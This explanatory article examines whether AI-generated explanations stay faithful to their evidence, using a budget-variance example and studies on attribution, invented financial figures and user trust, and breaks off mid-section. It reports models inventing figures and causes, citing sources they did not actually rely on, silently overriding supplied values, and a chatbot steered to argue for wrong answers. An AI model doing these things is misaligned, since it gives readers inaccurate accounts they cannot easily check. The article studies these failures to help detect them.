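# Can AI-generated explanations be made faithful to their evidence? Citations, invented figures and how to check them

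## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful to its evidence?

An AI-generated explanation is prose in which a language model, a program that produces text, accounts for something on record, such as why a company's revenue missed its budget, what a clinical trial found, or why a lender refused an application. Its evidence is the documents, tables or computed results it summarises. The explanation is faithful to the evidence if the evidence supports every statement in it. An explanation can be faithful in this sense even if the evidence is inaccurate or the model didn't actually use it.

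An invented example shows most of what can go wrong. A company planned to sell 10,000 units at $50 each but sold 9,200 at $52.

| | Units | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 10,000 | $50 | $500,000 |
| Actual | 9,200 | $52 | $478,400 |

Revenue fell short by $21,600, or 4.32% of the budget. A manager gives the table to a language model and asks what happened. The model writes: "Revenue came in 4.5% under budget at $478,400 because a competitor's launch cut unit sales by 8%; higher prices recovered $18,400."

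One of the figures in the sentence is wrong, and the table contains nothing about competitors. But the sentence reads well, and a busy manager would probably accept it.

### How a model writes a number

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. At each step the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, and software picks one and adds it to the text. The budget table is part of that text, so it shifts the probabilities, often strongly enough that the model copies a figure exactly. But the model produces "4.5" the same way it produces "because". The process doesn't look up a cell, run the division on a calculator or record where the digits came from unless a developer adds a step that does.

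Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that developers train most summarisers to predict, word by word, a summary that a person wrote. This objective does not necessarily reward faithfulness, because a summary can be probable as text and still be inconsistent with the document.

The same gap appears when the model is given no document. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. They trace such errors to fitting a model to the statistics of language, and then to tests that award points for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know". They warn against blaming the word-by-word method itself, since human speakers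 also produce one word at a time. Whichever explanation is right, the fact that a figure is specific and fluently stated is not evidence that it has a source.

### Claims and support

The first step in checking a text is to divide it into claims. A claim is one statement that a reader can check on its own, and a sentence may contain several. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) notes that a polished response can mix supported and unsupported claims, so a single verdict on the whole response cannot show which are which.

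A claim is sometimes only partly written out. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about penguins in which a citation is attached to the single word "tallest". The underlying claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. Likewise, a reader who sees "8%" has to supply the rest of the claim, which is that unit sales were 8% below budget.

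Evidence supports a claim when it entails the claim, meaning that if the evidence is true, the claim is true too. In language research the relation is looser than in logic, and amounts to what an ordinary reader would conclude. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,000 sentence pairs on this basis. They showed people a photo caption, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and asked for three new captions:

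- one that is definitely true ("There are animals outdoors"), which counts as entailment;
- one that might be true ("Some puppies are running to catch a stick"), which counts as neutral;
- one that is definitely false ("The pets are sitting on a couch"), which counts as contradiction.

People disagree even on material this simple. Bowman and colleagues collected five judgements per pair for about a tenth of the pairs. At least three judges agreed in 98% of cases, but all five agreed in only 58%. Agreement was weakest on the neutral label, perhaps because readers fill gaps from what they know of the world. This is a problem for anyone trying to catch invented causes, which usually belong under the neutral label.

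A claim is unsupported if the evidence contradicts it or does not contain it. The table contradicts the 4.5% figure, so a reader can prove the figure wrong from the table alone. Checking the competitor's launch requires another source, because the table has no information about it.

It can be harder than it looks to tell whether evidence contradicts a claim or just doesn't settle it. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) presents 185,445 claims for checking against Wikipedia, each labelled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". One claim was "Shakira is Canadian", and the evidence described Shakira as a Colombian singer. Thorne and colleagues advised "not enough info", though many people would call the claim refuted, because a person can hold two citizenships.

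Maynez and colleagues draw a similar distinction under other names. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source, and an extrinsic one adds material that the source lacks. These terms do not correspond exactly to contradiction and absence. One of their intrinsic examples is a summary that called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", which was neither confirmed nor contradicted in the article.

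A claim is also harder to support than to refute. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), a dataset of claims to check against text and tables, a claim counts as supported only if the evidence verifies every part of it, while one false part is enough to refute it. Checking a claim containing "highest" or "all" may require every cell in a column. So if the model had called this the company's worst shortfall of the year, the two rows above could not support the claim.

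### Attributable to identified sources

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines the usual standard for deciding whether a generated statement follows from a named source, "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). The system must supply, along with its statement *s*, an identified part *P* of a body of documents or data. The statement passes if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*".

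Before anyone applies that test, the statement has to make sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" does not, so the annotator uses the conversation around it to expand it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out." If a statement has no clear expansion, it fails. In their trials, Rashkin and colleagues hid the source during this step because readers who can see the source tend to forgive a vague sentence.

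The test does not require the source to contain the statement word for word. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date is enough to support the age of 25. Rashkin and colleagues also discuss a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a statement that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that the trilogy consists of those three films and assume that all three times refer to the theatrical editions. A derived figure can therefore be attributable, but it often depends on an assumption.

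The standard is otherwise strict. Annotators judged whether the source supported all of the information in an output, and if one span was unsupported, the whole output failed. An output also failed if it had misleading wording, missing context or changes to "only slight details". Rashkin and colleagues applied the same rules to descriptions of tables, with the table and its titles as the source.

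By that rule the budget sentence fails outright. Sorting its parts is more informative:

| Claim | What the table yields | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $478,400 | The same figure | Copied |
| Revenue was below budget | $478,400 against $500,000 | Correctly derived |
| The shortfall was 4.5% | $21,600 ÷ $500,000 = 4.32% | Wrongly derived |
| Unit sales were 8% below budget | 800 ÷ 10,000 = 8% | Correctly derived |
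| Prices were higher than planned | $52 against $50 | Correctly derived |
| Higher prices recovered $18,400 | $2 more on each of 9,200 units | Correctly derived |
| A competitor launched a product | Nothing | Absent |
| The launch reduced unit sales | Nothing | Absent |

Rounding doesn't explain the 4.5%, since 4.32% rounds to 4.3%. Dividing the shortfall by actual revenue instead of the budget does give 4.5%, but readers can't tell from the sentence whether the model made that mistake.

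The 8% is less well supported than it appears in its row. "Cut unit sales by 8%" can be read as a fall from an earlier level, but the table compares sales only with a plan. A strict annotator could accept the arithmetic and still fail the phrase for its wording.

### A faithful statement can be false

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude truth from AIS, treating the source as given and leaving its quality to other measures. Suppose the company really sold 9,700 units but a clerk typed 9,200 into the table. Revenue would be $504,400, which is above budget, but a summary perfectly faithful to the table would wrongly report a shortfall.

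A claim can also be true but unfaithful. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for summaries, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. The claim "water is odorless" is true, but it is unfaithful to that passage. Similarly, a competitor may really have launched a product that quarter, and the news may have been in the model's training data. The claim would still be unsupported, because the manager asked for an explanation of the table and the table doesn't include a launch.

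Researchers disagree about whether true additions are a fault. Maynez and colleagues defended them, arguing that a good sports report draws on the writer's knowledge of the game. In one of their news examples, the journalist's own summary gave the year of an election, 2016, which the article had left out. But over 90% of the added material that annotators found in machine summaries was wrong. That percentage is out of date, because those systems were far weaker than current ones. The objection to additions in an explanation of data holds whatever the percentage is, because a reader of the budget sentence will assume that the claim about the competitor came from the company's figures and will trust it as much as those figures deserve.

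The word "hallucination" blurs these distinctions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) found that it still has no agreed definition. Early researchers used it for text that was unfaithful to a source. Later ones extended it to any factual error, and some now reserve it for errors that a model states with confidence. The claim about the competitor's launch, if true, is a hallucination in the early sense but not under a definition that requires factual error.

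### What the model relied on

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a design in which software first fetches passages that match a question, and the model then answers from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced it with a store of 21 million short passages from Wikipedia. Their model chooses each token with a probability written as

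p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where yᵢ is the next token, x the question, z a fetched passage and y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ the answer so far. The bar means "given". The passage is one of the things that influence the next token. The formula has no condition that the token must occur in the passage or follow from it.

What the model absorbed in training, its parametric memory, also influences the token. Lewis and colleagues looked at questions for which no fetched passage contained the right answer. On one standard question set, their system still answered 11.8% of these correctly, where a system that can only copy from passages would score zero. They counted this as an advantage, which it is for answering quiz questions. When the system wrote a clue about Ernest Hemingway, one passage dominated at the first word of each book title, and no passage stood out after that word. The same text generator completed "The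 Sun" as "The Sun Also Rises" without any passages, so the title was already in its memory.

Retrieval therefore gives a model evidence but doesn't ensure that its answer stays within that evidence. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, reports that models still often add unsupported material or contradict the retrieved passages, even when those passages are relevant.

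Faithfulness has another meaning in interpretability, the field that studies how models arrive at their outputs. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They warn of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

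The two meanings call for different checks. Anyone with the budget table can check the budget sentence against it, and AIS relies on that kind of human judgement. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement for their purpose, because people who could already see how the model reasons would not need the explanation.

A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the claim, and faithful if the model also relied on that passage in making the claim. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model has "Berlin" in memory, and a retrieved document also names Berlin. The answer and its citation look the same whether the model used the document or answered from memory and then cited a document that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation and found it to be common in their experiments.

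When a citation is correct, whether the model actually drew the claim from that source matters most if the reader can't easily check the claim. A reader can check "8%" against the budget table cited beside it with a few seconds of division, and the result stands however the model reached it. Wallat and colleagues are concerned with harder material, such as legal and medical documents, where a reader may not be able to judge whether a passage supports a claim and relies on the source's reputation instead. That reputation is a reason to trust the claim only if the claim actually came from the source.

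## Where do wrong figures come from, and how common are they?

The wrong figure in the budget sentence, 4.5% instead of 4.32%, could have come from a wrong division or a guess. It helps to know which, because a calculator prevents only some errors. The same budget table can illustrate six ways a figure can go wrong.

| Cause | What the table gives | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Miscopying | Revenue of $478,400 | Revenue of $487,400 |
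| Reading the wrong row or period | 9,200 units sold | 10,000 units sold (the budget row) |
| Changing the unit or scale | Revenue of $478,400 | Revenue of $478.4 million |
| Faulty arithmetic | A shortfall of 4.32% | A shortfall of 4.5% |
| Filling a gap | Nothing about last year | A fall of 3% on last year |
| Replacing a supplied value | An average price of $52 | $55, a list price from the training data |

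A long number usually takes several tokens, so a model can start it correctly and still get later digits wrong. A model can also easily take a figure from the wrong row, because the rows for budget and actual, or for this year and last, have the same labels and figures of similar size. Scale errors often occur because a heading such as "in thousands" appears only once, at the top of the table, far from the figure it applies to.

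### Looking up and calculating

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FAITH*, measured how often models get a figure right when the evidence contains it. They hid one figure at a time in management's commentary in the annual reports that 453 large American companies filed in 2024. The model had to restore the figure from the neighbouring sentences and the report's tables (19 on average). The published figures served as the answers, so nobody had to write them. Equivalent forms, such as $1,230 million and $1.23 billion, counted as the same.

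Zhang and colleagues kept a figure only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged that the context was enough to recover it. In a trial, finance experts agreed on 276 of the 287 figures that all three models rated recoverable. So the filter works, but it probably inflates the scores of those three models, which were later tested too.

The main set has 2,406 figures. These are the percentages that four of the 16 models restored correctly, with the number of figures of each type in brackets:

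| Model | All figures | Direct lookup (1,606) | One measure across periods (635) | Two measures (135) | Several steps (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 91.8 | 94.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 77.8 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 70.0 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 53.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5 | 47.8 | 49.9 | 43.7 | 10.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 95.6%. But its published scores for the four types average at most 93%, so at least one of these figures must be a misprint.

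Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as the calculation gets more complex. For the best models of 2025, the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on ratios than on lookups, and the last column contains only ten figures, so one answer changes a score by ten points. GPT-4.1's drop in accuracy on calculations with two measures is stronger evidence.

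Many of the misses had the right number. Gemini 2.5 Pro restored the number itself in 97.8% of cases and lost most of its marks on the unit. A wrong scale, however, counts as a wrong number, and this was the main source of error for some models. Llama 3.3 70B made so many errors like "$150" for "$150 million" that correcting them alone would have raised its score from 37.0% to 57.7%.

One case shows how a model can calculate correctly and still be far off. A property fund bought 90% of a venture, which paid $62.1 million for a shopping centre called Mohawk Commons. The hidden figure was the price of the fund's 90% stake. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million. They had ignored the mortgage that covered much of the purchase. A table in the report gave an ownership share of 18.1% and, for that share, $7.2 million of the mortgage. Gemini 2.5 Pro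 worked from there, in millions of dollars:

- the whole mortgage: 7.2 ÷ 0.181 = 39.7
- the owners' own money: 62.1 − 39.7 = 22.4
- 90% of that: 22.4 × 0.9 = 20.2

Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer counts as correct because it matches the published figure of $20.2 million. The model used the right calculation, but its answer matched only because of a small arithmetic error. 7.2 ÷ 0.181 is 39.8 to one decimal place, which gives $20.1 million, and the scoring would have marked that wrong. A calculator would have corrected the error but would not have changed the other models' answer of $55.9 million.

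### When the evidence has no figure

FAITH excludes every figure that the context can't supply. In practice, a model often has to write about something for which it has no number, and it should then leave the number out.

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested whether fine-tuning helps with this. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower collection of text. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,000 samples of financial prose, then trained that version further on 500 finance questions and 2,000 calculations. The original model and the two new versions all summarised the same 240 passages, 80 from real company filings and 160 synthetic. Half of the passages had no absolute figures, though some had percentages.

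| Share of summaries flagged for an invented sum of money | Passages without absolute figures (120) | Passages with them (120) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.8% | 11.7% |
| Trained on financial prose | 96.7% | 69.2% |
| Trained on prose, questions and calculations | 90.0% | 91.7% |

When the passage had no figures, the fine-tuned models still supplied revenue and operating cash flow, often repeating the same amounts. Across all 240 passages, "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries from the model with calculation training, and "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of those from the model trained on prose alone. One real passage stated only that a chipmaker's data-centre revenue had grown by 142%. The prose-trained model changed the growth to 13% and invented revenue of USD 1.3 billion, operating cash flow of USD 1038 million and a decline in operating income. It had evidently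 learned what a financial summary usually contains and added those items even though the passage lacked them.

When the passage did have figures, both models still inserted stock amounts that weren't in it. The rates for this half are less certain because Li and Liu's automatic detector looks for currency expressions and can flag correct ones. When Li and Liu inspected the original model's flagged summaries, they found that the model had copied real amounts correctly. The same fault could have inflated the fine-tuned models' rates in this half, but not in the half without figures, where any sum of money is invented.

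The training in calculation did teach some calculation. A version trained on nothing else came within 1% of the right answer on 32% of 50 finance problems, and the original model managed none. So the model that couldn't calculate almost never invented a sum, while the model with the most practice at figures did it in nine summaries out of ten. (The paper's abstract gives 98% for that model, but its tables give 90.8%.)

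Li and Liu also checked whether the amount of training explained the invented sums. A model trained on 3,500 samples of prose invented sums in 64.6% of summaries, compared with 90.8% for the model trained on the same amount of mixed data. However, the prose-only model often repeated one sentence over and over, which left less room for it to invent anything.

All of this evidence comes from one small model, and leading models may behave quite differently. It is still a warning for a company that plans to train a model on its own past reports. If every past report has a line on cash flow, the model will probably learn to write one even when it hasn't been given the figure.

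*Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models decline to answer, as they should, when they lack the relevant evidence. Its test, FailSafeQA, has 220 questions and writing tasks based on American annual reports. In some runs the researchers withheld the report, and in others they attached an unrelated one. OpenAI's o3-mini made something up in 41% of these cases, although it was the most reliable of the 24 models at answering misspelled or vague questions when it had the right report. Every model was better at answering than at declining.

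Almost all of the models did worse when the report was missing than when it was the wrong one. They also invented more when asked to write something, such as a blog post, than when asked a question. Explaining a budget variance is a writing task, so figures from question-and-answer tests may understate the problem. Palmyra-Fin scored highest on declining, at 80%, but it is made by Writer, the company that ran the test.

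Kamble and colleagues also corrupted up to 10% of the characters in the reports to imitate a poor scan. The share of acceptable answers fell from 98% to 90% for o3-mini and stayed at 95% for GPT-4o. Such damage, or a clerk's typing error, can make a figure wrong before the model reads it.

Those models date from early 2025. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, with results from August 2026, tested newer ones with 204 questions about a metric that the document doesn't contain. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence in 98.1% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, able to work in several steps, so its score is not strictly comparable. The best results are far better than those in FailSafeQA, though the tests differ. The spread should worry buyers, since Claude Opus 4.8 was not a weak model and still invented evidence almost one time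 in five.

### When the model has another figure in memory

Sometimes the evidence does contain a figure, but the model learned a different one in training. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues expected such conflicts to cause many errors. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), they gave nine open-weight models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak life and asked for one or a few sentences stating them. Each of the 912 lists had a true version, a false version with other real names, dates or numbers swapped in, and a fictional version with made-up ones. Another model, Kimi K3, scored the sentences from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the list.

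The true lists averaged 4.49 and the false ones 4.44. Even that small difference may come from the judge. Kimi K3 scored true lists 0.35 points higher than human annotators did, but false lists only 0.16 points higher, and that 0.19-point gap is several times the effect. When Kochelka and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the penalty for false lists grew to 0.18. That judge alone would have shown a clear effect, but its scores matched the human ones much less well.

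One objection to this experiment is that a model can't disbelieve a false date if it never knew the true one. The two largest models could tell true, false and fictional lists apart only a little over half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Kochelka and colleagues therefore also grouped the results by what each model took the list to be. The large models scored 4.94 on lists they took to be true and 4.92 on lists they took to be false. The small models scored 3.88 and 3.44, so disbelief, or something that accompanies it, seems to affect their scores.

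Models do replace supplied values in individual cases. When one list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620, despite an instruction to keep every value exactly as supplied. It also rejected 1848 as the release year of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, on the grounds that Kryl had not yet been born. A stronger instruction to treat the lists as authoritative did not help.

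Silently correcting the figure to 1620, as some readers would prefer, hides the error in the data from the person who could fix it. The same habit would also "correct" a surprising figure that happens to be right. The risk is probably small for a company's internal accounts, because the training data is unlikely to contain a conflicting figure. It should be larger for public facts, such as a well-known firm's revenue, where an earlier year's number may appear on many websites.

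### How often summaries of documents go wrong

Each of these experiments isolates one cause. Two public leaderboards measure more broadly how often leading models make claims that go beyond a document they have just read.

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting unsupported text, instructs each model to summarise more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, using only the passage and inferring nothing. Vectara's own detector then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. The rate excludes refusals, so Vectara also publishes how often each model produced a summary.

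When Vectara introduced this set of articles in late 2025, the lowest rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Several much stronger models did worse, including Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6% and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4, all above 10%. Longer and more technical articles produced higher rates. Vectara doesn't explain why the stronger models did worse. They may draw more inferences, which the prompt forbids even when the inferences are sound.

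A model can have a low rate on this leaderboard and still handle figures poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the leader, restored only 50.2% of the hidden figures in FAITH, against 91.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Summarising an article mostly involves leaving things out and rephrasing the rest, whereas FAITH requires a model to find one cell among 19 tables or work out a figure that isn't in any of them.

The rates also measure different things. Vectara's is the share of summaries with at least one error, while FAITH's is the share of individual figures that are wrong. If a model gets 2.2% of its numbers wrong, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in FAITH, and the errors are independent, a summary with ten numbers has about a 20% chance (1 − 0.978¹⁰) of containing at least one wrong number.

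Vectara's rates also depend on its detector, which makes mistakes. Tamber and colleagues, some of whom work at Vectara, have written about the detector's limits.

The other leaderboard is FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched with 1,719 examples. Each has a document and a request, such as a question or a summary. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, judge models first check whether the response properly addresses the request, and then whether the document fully supports the response. The first check means a model can't score well by refusing or by writing something safe and empty. The final score averages the verdicts of several judges, because a judge may favour models from its own family.

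The first leader, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%. The other 16.4% includes responses that failed to address the request, so it is not a hallucination rate. It isn't a rate of wrong figures either, because the test hardly covers derived figures like the 4.32%. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind launches new AI fact-checking benchmark with Gemini in the lead* reports that the task writers avoided tasks that needed mathematics.

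Google DeepMind has since revised FACTS Grounding and made it one of four parts of a wider suite, launched in late 2025. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with 68.8, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1 and GPT-5 with 61.8. These scores average grounding with image understanding, web search and recall from memory, so 68.8 is not Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on supplied documents.

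Closed-book tests, which supply no document, are even easier to misread. One is AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it guessed when it should have admitted that it didn't know. Two invented models show what this does:

| | Correct | Wrong guess | Declined | "Hallucination rate" |
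|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% |
| Model B | 40 | 18 | 42 | 18 ÷ 60 = 30% |

Model B has half the rate but gives more wrong answers. Neither rate indicates how often the model would misquote a table, because the test includes no table to miscopy or misread. The tendency to guess is relevant to gap-filling, so a buyer might reasonably treat a high rate as a reason to test for that. But a model can have a poor memory and still be excellent at summarising documents, or the reverse.

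### What better models fix

FAITH tests several sizes of the same model, which gives some idea of how much a stronger model helps. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got the number itself right in 57.9% of cases, Flash in 91.1% and Pro in 97.8%. GPT-4.1 nano did so in 71.9%, mini in 89.4% and the full model in 89.5%, so nearly all of the gain came between nano and mini. Most of these figures require copying, getting the scale right and routine arithmetic, and stronger models are clearly better at these. Models released since 2025 are presumably better still. FAITH doesn't report separately how often a model read the wrong row or year, so it's hard to be sure how much that error has declined.

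Gap-filling has improved less evenly. It depends on whether training rewarded a model for leaving a number out, and an otherwise strong model may not have learned to do this. Li and Liu's results suggest that later training can also undo what a model has learned. A team that fine-tunes a model, or switches to a newer one, should repeat its tests with questions that the documents can't answer.

Errors in choosing a calculation will probably persist longer than errors in arithmetic. The $55.9 million for Mohawk Commons came from correctly multiplying the wrong amount, and the 4.5% in the budget sentence may have come from correctly dividing by the wrong total. If software supplies the figures, the arithmetic will be right, but someone still has to specify which figure the sentence needs. Even a better model can't correct an error in the table unless something else in the evidence reveals it.

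## What does one wrong figure do to trust?

Even a very good model will sometimes put a wrong figure in a long report, and one argument is that a single wrong figure is enough to discredit the rest. Because it looks just like the right ones, a reader who finds it can't trust any of the others without checking them. Checking them all takes up the time the model was supposed to save.

### The odds of a clean report

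Suppose a report has 40 figures, each of them 99% reliable. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 figures are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

A manager who hears that a system is "99% accurate" probably doesn't expect one in three reports to contain a mistake. To reduce that to one in twenty, each figure would have to be 99.87% reliable, or about one error in 780 figures.

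Errors are often not independent, because one wrong figure can make others more likely. If a model misses the heading "in thousands", every figure it takes from that table will be wrong by the same factor, and a wrong figure for unit sales makes any percentage calculated from it wrong too. For the same average number of errors, clustering means that fewer reports contain an error, but those that do contain more of them. Each row below has an average of 0.4 wrong figures per report.

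| How the errors occur | Reports with at least one error | Wrong figures in a report that has any |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 33% | 1.2 on average |
| In groups of five that fail together | 8% | 5.2 on average |
| All 40 together | 1% | 40 |

The 33% is therefore close to a worst case. It could be higher only if an error in one figure made errors in the others less likely, and even then it could not exceed 40%.

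If errors were independent and the reader knew that the error rate was 1%, finding one wrong figure in a report of 40 would be no reason to doubt the other 39, because each would still be 99% likely to be right. But readers rarely know the rate, and an error is evidence about it. Suppose a reader thinks a system is equally likely to get 1% or 10% of figures wrong, and the first figure they check is wrong. That result is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so the reader should now think the higher rate is ten times as likely as the lower one. The expected number of errors among the remaining 39 figures rises from 2.1 to 3.6, which justifies more suspicion, though most of the figures are still probably right.

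Whether checking uses up the time a model saves depends on how long each check takes. If an analyst needs four hours to write the report by hand and the model needs almost none, checking 40 figures uses up the whole saving only if each check averages at least six minutes. Comparing a figure with an open table takes seconds, but tracing it to an unnamed page of a long filing could easily take more than six minutes.

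### When people see the error

Research on how people react to a machine's mistakes began before language models could write reports. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which gave the reaction its name, describes five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In three studies, participants used application data to forecast how well business students had done, and a statistical model made the same forecasts. In the other two, the task was to rank American states by number of airline passengers. Depending on their group, participants first saw how the model's forecasts compared with the true results, how a person's did, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own, would determine their bonus.

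The model was more accurate than the humans in every study. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for the students and 90–97% more for the states. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, and in most of the studies this included people who had seen it beat the human. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing a human make larger errors did not consistently reduce confidence in the human.

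These results don't transfer directly to a report. People expect a forecast to miss by a little, but a figure copied from a table is either right or wrong, so a wrong one may seem less excusable. On the other hand, Dietvorst and colleagues made people accept or reject the model for a whole round of forecasts, while a reader can keep a report and check the parts that matter.

In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer contained an error. After each answer, people rated its reliability and their overall trust in the model. Trust fell immediately after the error and rose again as correct answers followed, but far more slowly than the reliability ratings. In their comments, participants expressed lasting distrust despite the model's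 later accuracy.

The gap between the two ratings partly supports the argument about discredited reports. People could accept that an answer was right and still be wary of the model that produced it. But the argument also depends on people treating every later answer as suspect, and they did not.

The kind of error also matters. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, had 364 people watch a classifier label 14 images, either for military security or for moderating social media. In most groups it made one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was minor or severe, and came first, last or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. One wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Trust averaged 2.72 when a severe error came last and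 3.35 when a minor one did.

The effect of timing may be partly due to the study's design, because people who saw the error last gave their rating straight afterwards, without seeing the classifier recover. Freel and colleagues also conclude that late, severe errors damage trust more in a military setting, but the evidence for this is weaker. Individual comparisons were significant only in the military groups, and the main analysis found no significant effect of setting, either alone or in combination with severity and timing.

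How serious an error in a report is probably depends on what the figure is for. Writing 4.5% instead of 4.32% for the budget shortfall would change few decisions, but reporting the shortfall as a surplus could change many. A reader who found that second mistake in the last line of an otherwise accurate report might well react like Freel's military participants.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured trust by how much people would pay to use an AI tool. In the study, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. Software set a random price, and anyone who bid at least that much paid that price, so nobody could gain by bidding less than the chance was worth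 to them.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected reward at the success rate shown |
|---|---|---|
| One | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| Three | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| Five | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Four more failures reduced the expected reward by 20 cents but the average bid by only 6 cents. So the additional failures lowered trust, but by less than the success rates alone would justify. Bids were already low after a single failure, possibly because that failure caused most of the loss of trust. The experiment can't show this, because Anthis and colleagues had no group that saw a perfect tool. Some participants may also have bid low because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and doubted their ability to do that.

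Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to hurt trust more than failures on hard ones, because they are more surprising. Average bids were $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If the same holds for reports, readers may not be much harsher about a simple division error than about a subtle accounting mistake.

People's own accounts are similarly mixed. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Of those who used such tools, 49% said that hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Several adjusted their trust to the stakes. A few lost trust during the survey itself, when they saw an example of a hallucination. One of them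 was alarmed "because I had a lot of texts summarized". This person had found no mistakes in those summaries but now doubted all of them, as the argument predicts.

These studies suggest that a visible error lowers trust without eliminating it, and that people abandon a system over an error mainly when they must accept all of its output or none. A board that must approve or reject a report faces that choice, but an analyst with access to the underlying spreadsheet can check the figures and accept only some of them.

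### When nobody points out the error

In all of these experiments, participants saw the errors or were told about them. Dietvorst and colleagues showed the true result after every forecast, and Anthis and colleagues summarised the failures before asking for bids. Readers of a report usually aren't told which of its figures are wrong.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared students who learned the correct answer after each conversation with a chatbot with students who did not. The students first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time with some students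 and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

The percentages below are the shares of students who adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation. The first two rows come from separate experiments. The last two come from a single experiment in which randomly chosen students received feedback and the chatbot's fifth answer was always wrong.

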